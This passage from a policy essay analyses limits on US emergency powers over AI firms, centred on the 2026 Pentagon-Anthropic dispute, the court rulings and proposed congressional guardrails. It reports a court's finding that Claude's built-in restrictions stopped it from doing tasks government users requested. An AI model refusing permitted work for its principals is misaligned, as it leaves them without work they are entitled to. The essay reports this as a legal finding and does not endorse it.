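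The clause can instead forbid anyone to train a model on outputs they obtained through an emergency order or agreement. The developer's logs would help enforce this, because bulk collection tends to look different from normal use. But they would not settle every case, since an agency could use the model to analyze a large volume of intelligence reports, save the answers, and train on them a year later. Congress could at least reduce the temptation by requiring the agency to report how much it collects and to delete the answers when the project ends.

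Engineers' knowledge is harder to regulate than files. An engineer cannot memorize a model's weights but does remember which training methods worked or failed, and a competent team with enough chips could use that knowledge to build a similar model. The DPA's power to compel contracts doesn't cover employment, so the government would have to ask for volunteers. H.R. 7688 would make recruiting them easier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let private experts train for and temporarily join units of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of people from industry who can serve the government in an emergency. Some units could advise on how government and industry might use technologies such as AI. Engineers from the designer, the operator and the developer could end up in the same unit.

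A rule against this should apply only to federal assignments, because engineers ought to be free to change jobs. The government could place people from different firms on separate teams and forbid them to use their employers' secrets. It could also require people who had worked with one firm's secrets to wait before taking a federal assignment at another. These rules would slow the spread of knowledge, but they would probably fail after a long joint project, just as selling the rubber plants could not erase the companies' knowledge of the recipe.

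The shared data center is the most serious test because it might not require any transfer. The government builds or leases one large site. The designer installs its chips there, the operator runs the machines, and the developer loads its model. Each firm still owns its property, but a federal manager decides which jobs run.

Congress cannot count all hosting as a transfer, because a developer in a separated industry has no data centers and must keep its weights on another company's machines. The clause needs to distinguish hosting from control, and the best test is probably who holds the encryption keys. If the developer alone can unlock the weights, approve each use and remove them, the arrangement resembles ordinary cloud service. If a federal manager or the data center operator can do any of these things, the law should treat the weights as transferred. This distinction is more practical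 than it once was because some chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, although the operator's staff would still control the building and the power supply.

Even with perfect key control, the federal manager would choose the jobs and set the schedule for all three firms. A sharing clause cannot prevent this recombination by common direction, so the limits on the length and size of orders would have to prevent it. At most, the sharing clause can ensure that each firm leaves with the assets it brought and that nobody else keeps them.

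Enforcement would be a problem if all three firms were happy with the arrangement. Congress could deter the forbidden sharing by denying any participating firm the section 708 defense and the immunity in section 707. Displaced startups could then sue, as could competitors and state attorneys general if the sharing harmed competition. The firms' lawyers would have to weigh those suits against the value of the government's business before the 13-minute transfer began.

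## Pressure that never triggers the limits

A limit on emergency orders has no effect until an official issues such an order. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models without ever issuing an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Officials threatened to use the Act, then punished the company through procurement law and posts on social media. In November, officials reportedly discussed using the same Act to influence who would run Nvidia.

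### From a purchasing policy to a blacklist

Neither side disputes most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Once a model runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

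In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as the condition for a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

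The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon did not extend the deadline, although Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* reports that four senior senators, two from each party, privately asked it to.

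Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

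The formal designation, dated March 3, was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

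In her final ruling, on August 27, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had punished it without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, the procurement law that Hegseth cited. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she read it as covering covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and its own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract.

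The government's supporters think the judge gave too little weight to the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that the judge underestimated the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in a second case, which Anthropic was losing.

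That case concerned a separate exclusion under section 4713, a 2018 law. Challenges to such exclusions go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, where a three-judge panel declined in April to suspend this one. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during a military conflict (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the hearing in May, two of the judges called AI models unpredictable and questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. The third, Karen Henderson, sharply criticized his decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

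In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Anthropic's exclusion on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, and that a disagreement over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work as intended. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

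The difference comes partly from the statutes' wording, since section 3252 requires a possible "adversary" while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The judges also read the same history differently. Lin treated a 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as minor and fixed by Anthropic, because the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude. She also noted that Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

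On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

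| Government action | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat to use the DPA | Anthropic refused. Officials never invoked the Act, and neither court decided whether they could have |
| President's order to all agencies | Lin found it retaliatory and granted Anthropic an injunction |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
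| Designation under section 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Pentagon's choice to buy from other developers | Neither court restricted it |

### What the threat achieved

The DPA threat did not get the Pentagon what it asked for. It may have hurt the government in court, because Lin cited it as evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic dangerous. The threat implied that the company was essential to national defense, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger to national defense.

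Other developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, according to press reports that Rozenshtein cites. Those reports date from the day after the February 24 meeting or earlier, so the ultimatum to Anthropic probably does not explain those companies' decisions. The January contract policy and the value of the contracts are likelier causes, and some of the companies may have had no objection. This matters for a separated industry because the Pentagon got several competing developers to accept the same term by writing it into a purchasing policy, which was not subject to an expiry date or a vote in Congress.

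Punishing Anthropic had quick effects too. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told the company they had doubts about staying. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The injunction prevented most of that loss, but it could not force customers who had left to return.

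The courts therefore stopped the widest sanctions but left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems. Any government would have much of that freedom, because it has to be able to choose its suppliers. The limits that worked were the First Amendment, the right to fair procedure and the terms of a procurement law, none of which is a limit on emergency powers.

### How a threat changes a company's calculation

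James Baker, the former military appeals judge, observes that an available power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein similarly argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. If so, the uncertainty about what the DPA allows was useful to the Pentagon, because a ruling might have gone against it.

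Suppose that doing what the government wants would cost a company *C*. If it refuses, it pays legal costs *L*, loses business worth *B*, and faces a probability *p* that a court will make it comply anyway. On money alone, it should give in when

*C* < *L* + *B* + *pC*.

Suppose complying with a government demand would cost a cloud operator $100 million. Refusing would cost it $10 million for a lawsuit and $80 million in lost federal business, with a 25 percent chance that it loses the case and has to comply anyway. Refusing therefore costs $115 million on average, $15 million more than complying, so the operator gives in even though it would probably win in court.

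Under the formula, a statute that plainly forbids the demand lowers *p* to about zero. Refusing then costs $90 million, and the operator resists. This is the reformers' reply to Baker, and it is correct as far as it goes. But a clear statute does not reduce *B*, the business that officials can threaten. If they can threaten $160 million of business instead of $80 million, the operator gives in again.

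The commercial ban on Anthropic illustrates the problem. The ban was about as clearly illegal as it could be, since the government's own lawyers later declined to defend it. Hegseth announced it anyway, and several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Justice Department stated only during the litigation that the measures would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports. Customers deciding what to do in the first week of March did not have that assurance.

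A company can at least challenge a formal order. Charlie Bullock, whose analysis of the DPA Rozenshtein draws on, thought Anthropic would most likely comply with such an order under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and ask a judge for a restraining order within days. A company that is threatened privately can do neither. Courts can generally review a federal agency's decision only once it is final, and Lin could review Hegseth's ban on contractors because Hegseth had posted it on X as an order with immediate effect. If he had instead told a few contractors the same thing by phone, Anthropic might never have learned why they left.

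Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that other firms would resist. The company said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose, so its *C* was unusually high, and much of it was not financial. A chip designer told to move a government order ahead of others, or an operator told to favor one customer, would seldom have such a reason to resist.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

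Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over an extramarital affair, amid allegations of a link to Chinese intelligence that Beijing denies. Nvidia's board said it was not considering his return, but he was back on November 23. Three days later the Washington Post reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the DPA to pressure the board. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. A Pentagon official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal.

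Even if the Post's sources are right, they describe only a discussion among officials. The published accounts do not establish that anyone delivered the threat to Nvidia, so the episode cannot show that the DPA worked as leverage. The board also had other reasons to change its mind, including lobbying by prominent Silicon Valley figures who thought Huang was essential to American AI.

The evidence of ordinary political influence is much better, because Trump himself said he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them". The Jerusalem Post relays a New York Times report that Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider him a security threat. Few officials knew about these conversations. The board later said it was confident about security after "input from senior levels of the United States government".

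A separation law would not apply to any of this, since no shares or assets changed hands. Yet a chief executive who owes the job partly to the president may be more willing to help when the president wants chips for a federal project. The same could happen at the cloud operator and the model developer, so that the chief executives of three separately owned companies would all owe their jobs partly to the same president.

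Of the five guardrails, disclosure comes closest to covering this kind of pressure. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked what officials had told the board, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked which officials had given the input. A contact rule would give Congress both answers without waiting for a scandal. It could require federal officials to record any communication with the three firms about their leadership, customers, production or use of weights, and to send the record to the responsible committees within a few days. An official could ignore the rule to hide a call, but if the law also required the firms to keep records, the company's lawyers would still have one.

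### Banning retaliation

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, responded to the Anthropic dispute with an amendment to the DPA. His office told Axios in early March that it would bar federal agencies from retaliating against vendors of AI and other emerging technology. No such ban is in force, and H.R. 7688, the bill he planned to amend, has not become law.

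The idea is sound because it addresses *B*, the lost business that makes a threat effective. It would also close a gap in legal protection among the three firms. The First Amendment already forbids retaliation for speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. A developer that argues publicly about AI safety can use that protection, but a chip designer that quietly declines to reorder its production has little basis for a claim because it has said nothing in public.

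The two Anthropic rulings show where such an amendment would need careful drafting. Lin could identify a retaliatory motive because the president and Hegseth had announced it in angry posts and the Pentagon had complained in its memorandum about the company's behavior in the press, but more careful officials would leave no such evidence. Under Katsas's reasoning, excluding a company for refusing a contract term is not retaliation for speech. If Liccardo's amendment left "retaliate" undefined, a court could adopt that distinction, and the ban would not cover the situation that prompted it. The appeals court's reading of "supply chain risk" makes this problem more pressing. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct the term covers and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

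But Congress can't treat every lost contract as retaliation, or the Pentagon would have to keep buying a product that doesn't meet its needs. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing that a model will do what soldiers ask of it. A workable rule would let an agency stop buying for its own use but forbid it to go further, for example by pressing other agencies or private customers to drop the company, or by threatening to use a power the law doesn't give it.

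Congress could also shift the burden of proof. If an agency penalized one of the three firms within six months of a refusal, it would have to show that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Courts already use a test like this in First Amendment cases, and the government failed it in California. The ban would have to apply expressly to sections 3252 and 4713, since a rule in the DPA might otherwise cover only actions under the DPA.

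A ban on retaliation would protect the firm that refuses, but it would not help a startup that loses its computing time because the operator gave in. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that two states and several social media users could not sue over federal pressure on the platforms, largely because they could not show that the pressure had caused the platforms' decisions. A displaced customer would have the same difficulty. The contact rule could also help here by giving the customer evidence of what officials had asked for.

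### Contracts and shares

Congress appropriates the money that agencies spend, so it can attach conditions to ordinary federal contracts as firmly as to emergency orders. The sharing ban could therefore bar agencies from making a contract with the developer depend on handing over weights, or on taking direction alongside the designer and the operator. Disclosure would also work fairly well, because a policy such as "any lawful use" is a written instruction to many officials, and the government can hardly apply it in secret. Congress could require 60 days' notice before a new standard term took effect across the AI industry.

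Expiry dates work less well for contracts, because every contract already ends and agencies renew the useful ones. Having to approve every contract would overwhelm Congress, but it could vote only in the unusual case where one federal project has contracts with firms at all three stages, and those contracts together take more than, say, a fifth of any one firm's output.

Neither H.R. 7688's 15 percent cap on equity stakes nor the Senate defense panel's plan for an oversight board and briefings is law. At the end of November, Congress had still not finished the annual defense bill, which would carry the Senate proposals.

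Congress would learn from briefings what the Pentagon had bought, and a board might question a bad deal. But the Senate's restrictions would cover only the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department arranged the purchase of Intel shares. Neither proposal would stop the government from holding modest stakes at all three stages. The simplest remedy is to apply the separation rule to the government. All federal agencies would count as one owner, so if one held shares in a chip designer, none could acquire shares in a cloud operator or a model developer unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Congress could also make any federal shares nonvoting and require the government to sell them by a fixed date.

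Even nonvoting shares give the government some influence, because managers want to please a large shareholder that is also their customer and regulator. Huang's return suggests that the president may have this influence without owning shares.

### Voluntary review before release

Voluntary review, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing of models before release, is the hardest case because it can be worth having. Companies consent to it, so limits on emergency powers do not apply.

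Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company's consent is free. In April 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon in two courts, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on its new Mythos model. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and according to press reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Anthropic had good reasons of its own to want defenders to have Mythos, and it also had reason to want better relations with the government. Both probably mattered, and a law could not sensibly depend on separating them.

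Congress can instead regulate what the government does with the access. It could require written terms, sent to the committees, that state what the testers may examine and when the review ends. Without a fixed end, a developer waiting for a favorable answer may hold back a release that nobody has the power to block. A developer should also be able to withdraw from the review without losing federal business, and the retaliation ban could guarantee this. The testers should report dangers to the agencies that can act on them, but should not pass a model's commercial details to officials who buy AI or negotiate with the developer's competitors.

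The last condition has a precedent in the rule that the under secretary for intelligence must assess supply chain risk. The rule was meant to keep that judgment separate from procurement, but the Pentagon let its negotiator write the assessment. Lin held in August, nearly six months after the designation, that this broke the department's own regulations. A similar rule for model review would work better if the developer received the name and office of every official with access to its results, and could object before the government acted on them.
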